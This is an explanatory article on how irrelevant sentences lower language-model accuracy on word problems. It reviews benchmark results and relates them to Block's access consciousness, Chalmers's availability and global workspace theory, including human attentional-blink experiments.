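# Distractor interference in language models: a capacity limit on access, or information that is not available?

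## What is in dispute when an irrelevant sentence derails a language model?

Distractor interference is a loss of accuracy in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It occurs when someone adds information that the correct answer does not require, called a distractor, to a problem that the model otherwise solves. The effect is a practical problem because real requests contain a lot of irrelevant information. It also seems to bear on the theoretical question of whether the information a language model holds is available to its reasoning in general or only to some parts of the model.

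A small example contains most of what is at issue:

> Lena buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils. Her brother owns 9 pens. How many pencils does Lena have?

The answer is 24. The sentence about the brother is the distractor, and a model shows interference if it answers 24 without that sentence and something else with it. One wrong answer proves little because a model's output can vary from run to run, so the comparison has to cover many such pairs. A leading model of 2026 would rarely get a problem this easy wrong, but the example is useful because a reader can follow every number in it.

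If the model answers 33, it has added the brother's 9 pens to Lena's 24. This is an intrusion error, in which the answer uses the irrelevant item. If the model answers 6, it has given the number of pens in one box and left out the number of boxes. This is an omission error, in which the answer lacks an item it needs.

The answers 33 and 6 are both marked wrong, but they point to different problems. A model that reaches 33 by adding 9 to 24 has used both the 4 and the 6, so it has lost neither number. It has failed to act on the fact that the nine things are pens and belong to someone else. A model that answers 6 has dropped a number it needed, although the result shows no sign of the 9. Some answers can't be classified without seeing the working. For example, 15 could come from subtracting 9 from 24, which would be a pure intrusion, or from adding 9 and 6, which would be both an intrusion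 and an omission.

### From words to an answer

Almost all current language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The division can look arbitrary. Huang and Wang (2026) note in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* that the model Qwen3-VL has a single token for "bicycle" with a space in front of it, but splits the same word without the space into "b" and "icycle".

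At each token, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each of the model's layers reads from this vector and adds to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as a shared memory. At the first layer, the vector holds little more than the identity of its token. By the last layer, it has changed enough that a fixed matrix can turn it into a score for every possible next token. In between, the vector at "6" might come to carry the information that this is a number of pencils, that it applies to each box, and that the boxes are Lena's.

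Attention is the operation that moves information from one position to another. At each position, the model assigns weights to the earlier tokens and mixes information from them into the current vector. To produce 24 immediately after the question, it has to combine what it has encoded at "4" and "6" and keep what it has encoded at "9" from affecting the answer. Because attention draws only on earlier tokens, the model cannot use the question when it processes "9 pens", so it has to determine later that the pens are irrelevant. Psychologists also use the word "attention" for a person's concentration on one thing at the expense of others, but it is disputed whether the two have more than a name in common.

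Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, for instance "4 boxes of 6 pencils make 24 pencils". Attention can draw on these tokens like any others in the text, so a number is much easier to use again once the model has written it down. Mistakes can be reused in the same way. If the model wrongly goes on to write "and 9 more make 33", everything after that starts from 33.

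### Access, availability and experience

Whether a language model can reason with a fact it contains is a question about access consciousness, a term introduced by the philosopher Ned Block. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, calls a state access-conscious if being in that state makes a representation of its content "poised" to serve as a premise in reasoning, to rationally guide action, and to rationally guide speech. These three conditions are together sufficient, but Block does not think all of them are necessary, since a chimpanzee may have access-conscious states even though it cannot report what it sees. Speech is the least important of the three to the concept, though it is often the best practical guide to whether a state is access-conscious.

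The word "poised" is important in Block's definition of access-consciousness. In a note he explains it as "ready and waiting", on the verge of use, which is more than being disposed to be used. Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, illustrates the difference with a Tintin book lying on the floor. Someone who sees the book is disposed to reach for it if they want it, and to say that it is there if asked. Almost any belief or perception brings dispositions like these, so a definition based only on dispositions would make almost every mental state access-conscious. Poise is a stricter condition, because a person can see the book all afternoon without ever being on the verge of doing anything about it.

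The word "rationally" also excludes information that a person can use only to guess when prompted. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex have a blind area in their field of view. They say they see nothing there, yet when an experimenter makes them choose, they can guess reliably whether a line in that area was vertical or horizontal. Their brains clearly hold some information about the line, but Block does not call this access, because the patients cannot reason from the information or act on it unprompted. A thirsty patient, for example, would not reach for a glass of water in the blind area. Block takes this example from the psychologist Anthony Marcel and warns that it is somewhat idealised. Block grants that excluding such cases is a choice. Access comes in degrees and kinds, and a looser definition could include the guesses.

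None of this concerns experience, which Block calls phenomenal consciousness and describes as there being something it is like to be in a state. In the 1995 article, Block mostly criticises people who conflate experience with access. To distinguish them, Block describes someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. According to Block, this person experienced the noise all along but had access to it only from noon. The example relies on introspection, as Block admits, and a reader may doubt that it shows experience without access, but the concepts differ even if it doesn't.

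Research on language models tends to address access consciousness rather than phenomenal consciousness. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) says its results might be evidence for a form of access consciousness in models but do not directly address phenomenal consciousness. The Anthropic researchers take no position on how the two are related. Interference could not show whether a model has experiences, and the dispute about it concerns only access.

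A person can know something without having it in mind. Silby (1998), in *On A Distinction Between Access and Phenomenal Consciousness*, reports Block's example of a fact many people learned at school: the Earth is 93 million miles from the sun. They can use this fact whenever they need it, but ordinarily it is not poised to control anything they do. Stoljar quotes a similar case from the philosopher Tyler Burge, who describes imagining a rainy night in Salisbury with philosophical thoughts in the background that he could bring to consciousness at any moment.

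Information is available if the system could select it and use it for many purposes. It is accessed once the system has selected it and is using it. In *Availability*, a commentary on Block's article, Chalmers (1997) applies this distinction to the drill. On his account, the noise was directly available the whole time, but the person did not access it.

Chalmers interprets a well-known experiment by the psychologist George Sperling in the same way. Sperling flashed small arrays of letters, such as three rows of three, for about a twentieth of a second. People said they had seen all or most of the letters, but could name only about half. Sperling then sounded a tone immediately after the flash to indicate which row to report. People could usually name every letter in that row, whichever row it was, but hardly any others afterwards. They could not have prepared for a particular row, because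 the letters had already gone when the tone sounded. Chalmers suggests that in the nine-letter case, all nine letters were available and people accessed three, which made the rest unavailable. If that is right, failing to use an item now is poor evidence about whether it was available a moment ago.

Chalmers would go further and define access consciousness itself as direct availability for global control, meaning control of a wide range of behaviour. The unnoticed drill would then qualify, though it does not under Block's definition. So if a model could have used the 4 in the pencil problem but did not, the 4 might meet Chalmers's definition but not Block's. Two people could then disagree about whether the model had "access" to the 4 while agreeing about everything inside the model.

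Block later gave up the word "poised". In *Some Concepts of Consciousness*, a revised version of the article, Block counts a representation as access-conscious if it is "broadcast for free use" in reasoning and in the direct rational control of action. Block made the change because poise is a matter of what a state is apt to do, whereas experience actually occurs, and Block wanted a notion of access that would mirror experience as closely as information processing can. Stoljar doubts that the new wording helps, since being broadcast *for free use* also looks like a fact about what could happen. Stoljar would rather keep poise and also require that it result from the person's attending to the content. The older wording survives in work on AI, where the Anthropic researchers describe accessible information as "poised" for use.

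### The global workspace

Block took "broadcast" from the psychologist Bernard Baars, who proposed the global workspace theory in the 1980s. In this theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that run in parallel and mostly in isolation. A process can use its own information locally, but other processes can use that information only once it enters the workspace, a shared channel that many processes can read. Broadcast is the step that makes selected information readable by all of them at once. The survey *Theories of Consciousness* divides the processes into perceptual systems, which supply representations, and the mechanisms of reporting, reasoning, deciding and remembering, which consume them. The channel has a limited capacity, so contents compete to enter it, and a person's attention helps to determine which succeed. According to He and Wu's (2026) summary of the theory in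 *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, information is conscious if other processes can access and use it, regardless of where it is stored. The evidence for the theory comes from human brains, and how far it applies to a transformer is an open question.

### The argument from interference

The case against general availability in language models starts from the kind of failure that Lena's pencils illustrate. Set out in steps, it runs:

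1. The model encodes the facts it needs, namely that there are four boxes, that each holds six pencils, and that the question is about Lena's pencils only.
2. When a distractor is present, the model fails to use at least one of these facts.
3. If the facts were globally available to the model, it would use them.
4. So the facts are not globally available to the model.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise or find an ambiguity. The model's success on the problem without the extra sentence gives some support to the claim that it encodes the facts, but the support is indirect because the extra sentence might disturb the encoding. Better evidence would come from the model's internal states at the time it fails. Similar evidence exists for models that take in images as well as text. Huang and Wang cite a 2025 finding by Fu and colleagues that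 such a model can answer a question about a picture wrongly even though the visual information it needs is still readable in its intermediate states. Those tests did not use distractors, but they show that a model can encode a fact and still answer as if it had not.

If the argument succeeds, the nearest human comparison is the patient with the blind area, in whom information is present and may even influence a forced choice, but the processes that reason and report cannot use it. This condition can be called missing availability, meaning that the system has stored or encoded the information but the information cannot reach the processes that need it, even when nothing competes with it. Such information would fail both Block's test for access consciousness and Chalmers's more lenient one.

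Defenders of a workspace reading reject the premise that available facts would be used. They reply that an available fact is used only if the system selects it, and a distractor may prevent that selection. If contents compete for a limited channel, some must lose, and one that loses on a particular occasion may still have been eligible. *Game-Theoretic Foundations of Competition for Conscious Access* (2026) describes the usual picture, in which many candidate representations are processed in parallel and only a few can enter the broadcast channel at a given time. On that picture, the brother's 9 might take the place that the 4 would otherwise have had. Similarly, the person beside the drill may be too absorbed in conversation to notice the noise, loud as it is, but nobody would conclude that sounds from the street cannot reach their reasoning.

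Part of the dispute is over the phrase "globally available". Writers on the workspace often reserve it for contents that have already won the competition. *Game-Theoretic Foundations* says that only some representations "become globally available", and *Theories of Consciousness* treats availability to all mechanisms as a result of broadcast. In this sense, the argument's conclusion is true of every content that loses a competition, and a workspace theorist can accept it. It is a threat only in the other sense of "available", in which the drill was available before noon. In that sense, the conclusion means that the model could not have used the 4 even if nothing had stood in the way, which a wrong answer alone does not establish.

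Another possibility is that the model lost none of the numbers it needed, but may have taken the brother's pens to be part of the sum. Arithmetic exercises seldom mention a number that the pupil isn't supposed to use, so a model trained on many of them could reasonably learn to use every number. Such a model would have access to the 4, the 6 and the 9 but would misjudge which were relevant, as a child might who adds up everything on the page. The child's mistake would not be evidence that the child was unable to use the number of boxes.

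These readings differ in how well they explain the two wrong answers. Mistaken relevance easily explains 33, where the model multiplied correctly and then added a number it should have ignored. It explains 6 less well, because treating the pens as relevant is no reason to lose the number of boxes. Competition between contents explains 6 more easily, since the 9 could have displaced the 4. But 33 requires all three numbers, so a defender of competition would have to find something else that was lost, perhaps the information that the nine things were pens. Someone who believes the information was unavailable can say much the same about the pens, but then has to explain why the model answered correctly before the brother was added to the problem.

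## How much does irrelevant context harm model reasoning?

Researchers have measured distractor interference in large language models since 2023, mostly with arithmetic word problems like the one about Lena's pencils. These problems work well because each has a single correct answer, and researchers can add an irrelevant sentence without changing that answer. The drop in accuracy ranges from almost nothing to more than 60 percentage points, and much of the variation comes from the kind of distractor.

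### One added sentence

Later work builds on an experiment called GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context), which Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They started with GSM8K, a popular collection of about 8,500 school maths problems. They picked 100 that their model could solve with at least one of the prompting methods under test, then added one irrelevant sentence to each, just before the question. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three fairground rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets. The added sentence says that her neighbour rides 8 kilometres to the bus station every day. Jeanne still needs 8 more tickets, which is coincidentally the same number as in the added sentence.

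The sentences came from templates that varied in three ways. A sentence could be on the topic of the problem or off it. It could mention someone connected with a character, such as Jeanne's neighbour, or a stranger called Ada. The number in it could be within a factor of ten of a number in the problem or its solution, or well outside that range. The researchers checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and did not change the answers. This gave 58,052 problems, and they tested code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family that is long out of date, on a sample of 4,000.

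When the prompt included one example solved with a chain of thought, the model got 95% of the original problems right and 72.4% of those with distracting context. With least-to-most prompting, in which the model first splits the problem into smaller questions, accuracy fell from 94% to 77.5%. When the model had to write a short computer program instead, accuracy fell from 83% to 54.4%.

Shi and colleagues also counted how many of the 100 problems the model solved whichever irrelevant sentence they added. It solved only 6% with a chain of thought and 18% with least-to-most prompting. These results are less bad than they sound, because the sample contained about 40 versions of each problem. A model that got each version right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would solve all 40 versions of only about 13% of the problems.

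The topic of the irrelevant sentence mattered most. With a chain of thought, accuracy was 63.1% when the sentence was on the topic of the problem and 80.7% when it was not. Accuracy fell from 76.6% to 68.3% when the sentence mentioned someone connected with a character in the problem, and from 74.6% to 70.2% when it contained a number similar in size to those in the problem. With least-to-most prompting, these last two features changed accuracy by about one point or less. The most harmful sentences were the ones that looked most like part of the problem. We would expect this if the model misjudged relevance, but it could equally be that related contents compete more strongly.

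Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8% with chain-of-thought prompting and from 77.5% to 80.6% with least-to-most prompting. Using a worked example that contained a distractor had a similar effect. The largest gain came from self-consistency, sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer. With 20 samples, accuracy rose to 88.1% with chain-of-thought prompting and 93.4% with least-to-most prompting. Some of this gain was unrelated to distraction, since self-consistency also raised least-to-most accuracy on the original problems from 94% to 99%.

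The most informative result on availability is that, under both methods, at least one of the 20 samples was correct for 99.7% of the distracting problems. The distractor was in the prompt on every attempt, so if it had made a needed fact permanently unreachable, the model should have kept failing. The fact may still have been unreachable on the attempts that failed, and a few of the successes may have been luck.

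### New numbers and added clauses

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Apple, is often cited as evidence that language models cannot reason. The researchers changed GSM8K problems in two ways, only one of which involves distraction. For the main GSM-Symbolic test, they turned 100 problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, without adding anything irrelevant. For GSM-NoOp, short for "no operation", they also added a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the calculation.

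The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the 25 models.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
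| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers made little difference to most of these models. Mirzadeh and colleagues still took the general decline as a sign that models imitate solutions from their training data, but critics questioned whether there was a real decline. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, pointed out that the original score is uncertain because it rests on only 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, scored 88% on the originals and 82.1% on the new versions, but by their method, 88 correct answers out of 100 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 80% to 93%. When they tested each model separately, 21 of the 25 showed no significant change, three did worse and one did better. Taking the models together, they found weak evidence of a decline.

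Ivanova and colleagues also suspected that the new problems involved harder arithmetic. In the one template that the Apple researchers printed in full, a child has between 100 and 500 toys, compared with 62 in the original problem. They estimated that numbers this large would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on that template by 4.5 points even if the model set up every sum correctly.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) later supported both criticisms. It re-tested 20 of the models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Performance changed significantly in only eight models, and larger numbers explained half of those cases. In five of the eight, the effect was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats.

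The Apple researchers concede that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that it is misleading to treat each answer as a weighted coin toss, because someone who understands a school problem should solve it every time when only the names change. They found that Gemma2-9b was not this consistent. They also argue that models handle numbers of this size almost perfectly. The first argument somewhat weakens the claim that models reason perfectly, but it gives little reason to think that accuracy fell.

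None of this undermines the result for the added clause. Ivanova and colleagues applied the same tests to GSM-NoOp and found that every model did significantly worse than on the original problems. Długosz and colleagues did not include the added clauses in their study. The drops are far too large to be due to chance: GPT-4o scored 32 points lower than on the versions with only new names and numbers, and Phi-3-mini scored 63 points lower.

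Examples in the prompt did not reliably help. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause, which should have made the right method obvious. Several models did no better, although some otherwise weaker ones improved a lot. Eight solved examples of other problems with irrelevant clauses did not change Llama-3-8B's accuracy and slightly lowered Phi-3's. In GSM-IC, by contrast, a single example with a distractor raised accuracy by three or four points.

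The distractors may explain the difference. Jeanne's neighbour and the bus station have nothing to do with fairground tickets. A typical GSM-NoOp problem asks how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days and mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Those five are among the kiwis to be counted, so it is tempting to use the number in the calculation. Some such clauses could reasonably be read as relevant.

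### More distractors and longer solutions

Neither test varied the number of distractors systematically. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did so with GSM-DC, a benchmark that generates each problem from a graph. Each point is a quantity, such as the number of supermarkets on a campus, and each link defines how to calculate one quantity from another. A path through the graph leads to the answer, and any quantity off that path is a distractor. The benchmark can therefore add distractors without changing the solution, then check each step of a model's working against the correct path.

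The experiment tested six models on problems that needed two to five steps and had one to 15 distractors, with 100 problems for each combination. A solution counted as correct only if every equation in it was right and used quantities the model had already defined. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. Final-answer accuracy held up better, although the arithmetic used only the numbers 0 to 4, so faulty working could sometimes reach the right answer by chance. The experiment had no condition without distractors, so it measures the effect of adding more distractors but not the effect of the first one.

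Adding distractors did more harm when the solution was longer. Yang and colleagues describe the error rate as roughly proportional to the number of distractors raised to a power, which for Grok-3-Beta grew from 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones. A power of 0.49 would nearly quadruple the error rate between one distractor and 15, which is impossible because Grok-3-Beta already got 57% of the five-step problems wrong with one. According to the published accuracies, its error rate rose by a factor of about 1.4. Longer solutions may still be more vulnerable to distractors, but the formula gives a poor estimate of how much more.

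They also trained a small model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, on 30,000 GSM-DC problems. After training on problems without distractors, it solved 82% of new problems without distractors but only 36% of those with them. After training on heavily distracting problems, it still solved 82% without distractors and now solved 78% with them, so the loss from distraction fell from 46 points to about four. The model had the same architecture and size in both cases, so a fixed limit on what it can hold cannot by itself explain most of the original loss. Training might have taught it to recognise irrelevant quantities, or to use a limited capacity more efficiently.

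The improvement did not carry over well to longer problems. Training covered solutions of up to 15 steps. On problems of 16 to 22 steps, the better-trained model scored 19% with distractors and 20% without them, so length was the main obstacle.

### Results from 2026

Chatbots now work with retrieved documents and long conversations, and some recent tests use these as distractors. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) builds NoisyBench from 11 existing sets of problems covering question answering from documents, reasoning, alignment and the use of software tools. Seven models were tested on each set in four conditions: with no distractor, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a "hard negative", a passage that another model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Hard negatives usually lowered scores the most.

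The paper's headline figure is a relative drop of up to 80%. It comes from a single model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose average score fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives. The size of the drop depends heavily on the kind of average. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down, and this model's score on a customer-service test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a 45% drop, which is still large.

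The stronger Gemini-2.5-Pro lost 38.3% on the paper's measure, but the loss varied widely between tests. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, hard negatives lowered its score only from 87.7 to 83.2. On MuSiQue, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, its score fell from 87.3 to 37.4. A misleading passage may do more harm on MuSiQue because the model is supposed to get its evidence from passages. However, DeepSeek-R1-0528 fell from 76.0 to 41.4 on the same AIME problems. Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy under distraction declined as models reasoned at greater length.

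In these tests, the small model Qwen3-4B averaged 24.6 with hard negatives. A prompt intended to help raised this only to 25.0, and further training on worked examples with distractors lowered it to 16.7. Reinforcement learning raised it to 31.5 when the reward was for correct answers, and to 33.4 when the model was also rewarded for picking out the useful information.

Word problems remain easier to interpret, and *†DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) introduces DistractMath-BN, a set of 3,685 in Bangla (Bengali). It has three kinds of distractor, which Lena's pencils can illustrate. The first gives a quantity of the same thing belonging to someone else, such as 9 pencils owned by her brother. The second gives an unrelated property, such as the length of each pencil. The third describes an event that changes nothing, such as Lena planning to buy two more boxes and then deciding not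 to. GPT-4.1 and a native speaker checked that the distractors did not change the answers. The problems contained 2.7 distractors on average.

When distractors were added, ordinary models using a chain of thought after five examples lost up to 40.7 points of accuracy, with Qwen 2.5 3B falling the most, from 53.7% to 13%. One model lost only 3.2 points, but it had solved just 26.4% of the problems without distractors. Two reasoning models, which are trained to work at length before answering, lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points, even though both wrote nearly twice as much when distractors were present. Qwen 3 8B, for example, fell from 88% to 70.5% on one of the two source sets. Distractors that gave quantities belonging to someone else did the most harm. Total error rates with them ranged from 46% to 94% across the types of model, although these rates include mistakes the models would have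 made without distractors.

Al Nazi and colleagues then trained models to write out a graph of the calculation in which each quantity is labeled as a distractor or not. They trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with and without the labels to isolate their effect. The labels raised accuracy by 5 points, from 60.4% to 65.4%, on problems with added distractors, but by only 0.6 points on problems without them. Deciding explicitly what is relevant seems to help, though many errors remained.

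These word-problem results come from fairly small models, but distractors can also mislead larger ones. *BanglaMATH* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025) reports that distracting information easily misled Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, the only two of the five models tested that scored at least 80% on the ordinary problems.

The most recent test of a frontier model is *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026). Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so the paper used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses meant to be irrelevant, then tested that model, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o. With all 945 clauses included, accuracy fell by almost the same amount as in the original study. With only the 117 clauses that GPT-5.5 judged truly irrelevant, it fell by 0 to 2 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from no change, though a sample this small could hide a loss of a few points. The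 result also held for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the smaller loss is not simply due to better models.

A search found no distraction tests of the frontier models released in late 2026. The March result suggests that these models would lose little accuracy on school problems with plainly irrelevant clauses, but it does not cover long documents or hard negatives.

### Intrusions and omissions

Accuracy scores do not show whether a model used the irrelevant item or lost a needed one. Finding out requires reading the wrong answers, and two of the papers print some. The table sorts eight of these answers, which respond to four problems.

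| Problem | Model | Correct answer | Model's answer | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soap for a year | code-davinci-002, chain of thought | 48 dollars | 96 dollars | Omission |
| Soap for a year | code-davinci-002, least-to-most | 48 dollars | 960 dollars | Intrusion and omission |
| Soap for a year | code-davinci-002, program | 48 dollars | 192 dollars | Neither |
| Kiwis | o1-mini | 190 | 185 | Intrusion |
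| Kiwis | Llama3-8B | 190 | 185 | Intrusion |
| School supplies | o1-preview | 291 dollars | 261.90 dollars | Intrusion |
| Bread and muffins | o1-preview | 60 dollars | 39 dollars | Intrusion |
| Bread and muffins | o1-mini | 60 dollars | 39 dollars | Intrusion |

The five pure intrusions all come from GSM-NoOp. In the kiwi problem, both models added up the three days correctly but subtracted the five small kiwis. In the school supplies problem, o1-preview took 10% off today's prices because the question mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year. In the bread problem, which asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins, both models first subtracted the items the buyer planned to give away. In all five cases the model used every number it needed, so none of the errors came from leaving out a relevant number.

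In one GSM-IC problem, a bar of soap costs Maria 8 dollars and lasts two months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. The distractor is that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every 10 months. With least-to-most prompting, the model wrote that Maria buys soap every 10 months. It replaced Maria's interval with the neighbour's, as one would expect if the two intervals competed for a single role in the calculation.

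With a chain of thought, the model multiplied 8 by 12, as if a bar lasted one month. It did not use the irrelevant 10, but it also left out the two months that a bar lasts, even though it had just copied out the whole problem. The number it needed was in its own working, where attention could reach it, but did not affect the result. The program used the two months but multiplied by 2 instead of dividing, so it neither used the distractor nor lost a number.

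Intrusion therefore occurs in six of the eight answers and omission in two. These proportions cannot be generalised, because the researchers chose the examples to illustrate a point. Mirzadeh and colleagues wanted to show models turning irrelevant statements into operations, and Shi and colleagues wanted to show that one sentence can cause different kinds of error. Shi and colleagues say that using the irrelevant number was a common mistake but give no count. The type of distractor probably matters as well, since a clause about small kiwis suggests subtracting something, while a neighbour's shopping habits do not suggest any particular step.

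Researchers could count each kind of error with GSM-DC, whose program already marks a model's path as wrong if it includes an irrelevant quantity or lacks a required one. Yang and colleagues combine the two checks into a single score, so their published results cannot show which error becomes more common as distractors are added. Al Nazi and colleagues break down model errors by the kind of distractor, which does not show this either. Until someone publishes separate counts, the claim that distractors mostly cause errors by intruding into the working rests on a few selected examples.

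## What does global workspace theory predict about competing information?

Workspace theorists who expect interference are relying on the idea of competition, which has been part of global workspace theory since Bernard Baars set it out in a 1988 book. In lecture slides, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene (2026) summarises Baars's view that only one coalition of specialised processors at a time sends its outputs to the workspace, which has a limited capacity.

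However, how much interference the theory predicts depends on what counts as one content, because processors can form coalitions. In Lena's problem, the processors that represent the number of boxes and the number of pencils in each box could form one coalition, and then the 4 and the 6 would enter the workspace together without competing. The brother's 9 pens would compete with them only if the processors representing the pens stayed outside that coalition.

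### From specialised processors to ignition

Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, proposed how a brain might implement the theory. Specialised processors handle perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention, mostly through short and medium-range connections. Workspace neurons have long fibres that link distant areas of the cortex. They connect to one another so heavily that one pattern of activity takes over the workspace and inhibits the workspace neurons that are not part of it. The processors can hold several representations at once, but only one can be active in the workspace.

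Workspace neurons also send signals back to the processors. In a computer simulation of the proposal, the activity of a processor unit is

sigmoid(A × F(D))

Here A is the unit's ordinary input, D is the signal from the workspace, and the sigmoid function outputs a value between 0 and 1. F(D) equals 1 when the workspace sends no signal. It approaches 2 under strong excitation, which almost doubles the unit's input, and 0 under strong inhibition, which almost cancels it.

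The researchers tested the simulation on the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word printed in a different colour, such as "red" in green ink, and have to name the ink colour. The word is a distractor, and it interferes because people have far more practice at reading words than at naming colours. The simulated network had four units for words, four for ink colours and four for spoken names, with stronger connections from the word units than from the colour units.

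The network could name the word without workspace activity, even when the ink conflicted with it. When the researchers began to reward it for naming the ink instead, it kept naming the word. The errors triggered activity in the workspace, which varied for about 30 trials before it settled into a pattern that amplified the ink colour and suppressed the word. For some time after that, any lapse in workspace activity immediately caused an error. With further practice, the connections from ink to name grew stronger and those from word to name grew weaker, until the network could name the ink without workspace activity.

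This simulation shows how workspace theory can explain distraction without a full workspace. The word reaches the response along a well-practised route outside the workspace, and it causes an intrusion error when the workspace fails to suppress it. A full workspace should mostly produce omission errors, because a needed item never gets in. Most of the wrong answers printed in studies of word problems are intrusions, like answering 33 for Lena's pencils, so they look more like the Stroop network's errors than the effects of a full workspace.

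Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, explain how information enters the workspace. Active processor neurons excite workspace neurons, which send back signals that amplify the processor neurons' activity. If the original activity is too brief or too weak, this loop does not start. In a small simulated network, a short burst of input travelled through a whole chain of processors but caused only faint, passing activity in the workspace. A slightly longer burst caused strong activity that sustained itself after the input ended. Workspace theorists call this sudden transition ignition.

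Dehaene and Naccache tentatively identify three things that require the workspace: keeping information active after its source has gone, combining mental operations in a new way, and starting an action intentionally. Automatic processes can continue while the workspace is busy. A task can be automatic even if the computation is complex. Practised readers recognize a word without effort, although this takes complex computation, while most people need conscious effort to subtract 8 from 21, which is trivial for a machine. Lena's problem would probably take a person conscious effort too.

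### Evidence for a bottleneck in people

People can miss things in plain view when their attention is elsewhere, which is called inattentional blindness. Dehaene and Naccache describe experiments in which Arien Mack and Irvin Rock gave people a demanding visual task at one point on a screen. On a single trial, something unexpected appeared at another point, typically for 200 milliseconds, which is long enough to see it when nothing else is going on. A large percentage of people did not report it and, when asked, denied it had been there. In some conditions, people missed a large black circle that appeared for 700 milliseconds at the centre of their gaze. They still processed some of what they missed, since an unseen word strongly influenced how they later completed word beginnings.

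This effect depends on surprise, so each person can provide only one useful trial, but researchers can repeat the test using the attentional blink. People watch a rapid stream of items, such as letters, and report two targets, such as digits. They often miss the second target if it comes within about half a second of the first, although they usually see it if it follows immediately. Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues (2006), in *Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing*, report an experiment in which the brain's early response to a missed word was large and, for about 180 milliseconds, almost identical to its response to a word that people saw. Yet people gave the missed words the lowest visibility rating, the one they used when no word had appeared. Competition after the early stages of vision can explain these misses, but a weak signal cannot.

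A competitor can also delay a response without preventing it. When people do two quick tasks in close succession, they respond more slowly to the second signal the sooner it follows the first, an effect called the psychological refractory period. Marti, Sigman and Dehaene (2012), in *A shared cortical bottleneck underlying Attentional Blink and Psychological Refractory Period*, tested whether this delay and the attentional blink have the same source by producing both in one experiment.

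Participants pressed a button to classify a tone as high or low, then pressed another to report whether a Y or a Z had appeared in a stream of other letters. The stream showed a new letter every 100 milliseconds, and the Y or Z appeared 100, 200, 400 or 900 milliseconds after the tone. Because participants heard the tone but saw the letters, a clash within a single sense could not explain any interference.

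When the gap between the signals shrank from 200 to 100 milliseconds, the response time to the letter grew by about 100 milliseconds. People therefore gained nothing from seeing the letter earlier, as if it had to wait while they were still processing the first signal. Shortening the gap from 900 to 400 milliseconds made little difference to response times. Response times for the two tasks correlated strongly at the shortest gap (0.62) but only weakly at the longest (0.18).

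On other trials with the same signals, people did not respond to the letter at all. This happened more often when the gap was short, especially if they had been slow to respond to the tone. Recordings of the brain's magnetic fields suggested why. Signals about 270 and 350 milliseconds after the letter were not delayed, even when the tone task was still under way. Later signals, which normally peaked at about 430 and 550 milliseconds, were delayed when people responded late and much weaker when they missed the letter. A missed Y or Z still produced activity that an ordinary letter in the stream did not, so the brain had picked out the target even though people did not respond to it.

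Marti and colleagues infer that both effects arise at a central stage that deals with one task at a time. The letter stays in a short-lived sensory store while the tone task occupies that stage. If the tone task finishes soon enough, the person responds to the letter late; otherwise, the letter fades before it reaches the central stage.

The experiment is good evidence for a bottleneck, but it has weaknesses. The researchers analysed brain recordings from only ten people, chosen partly because they showed a blink. Six of the 18 people with usable behavioural data missed the letter on fewer than 10% of trials at the shortest gap, though the same behavioural effects appeared in the group as a whole. The researchers also counted a letter as missed whenever a person did not respond to it, so they might have counted letters that people saw but did not answer in time. A single central stage may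 also be too simple an explanation. *Distinct neural bases of subcomponents of the attentional blink* reports that the blink affects two neurally separable processes, detecting that a target is there and discriminating which one it is.

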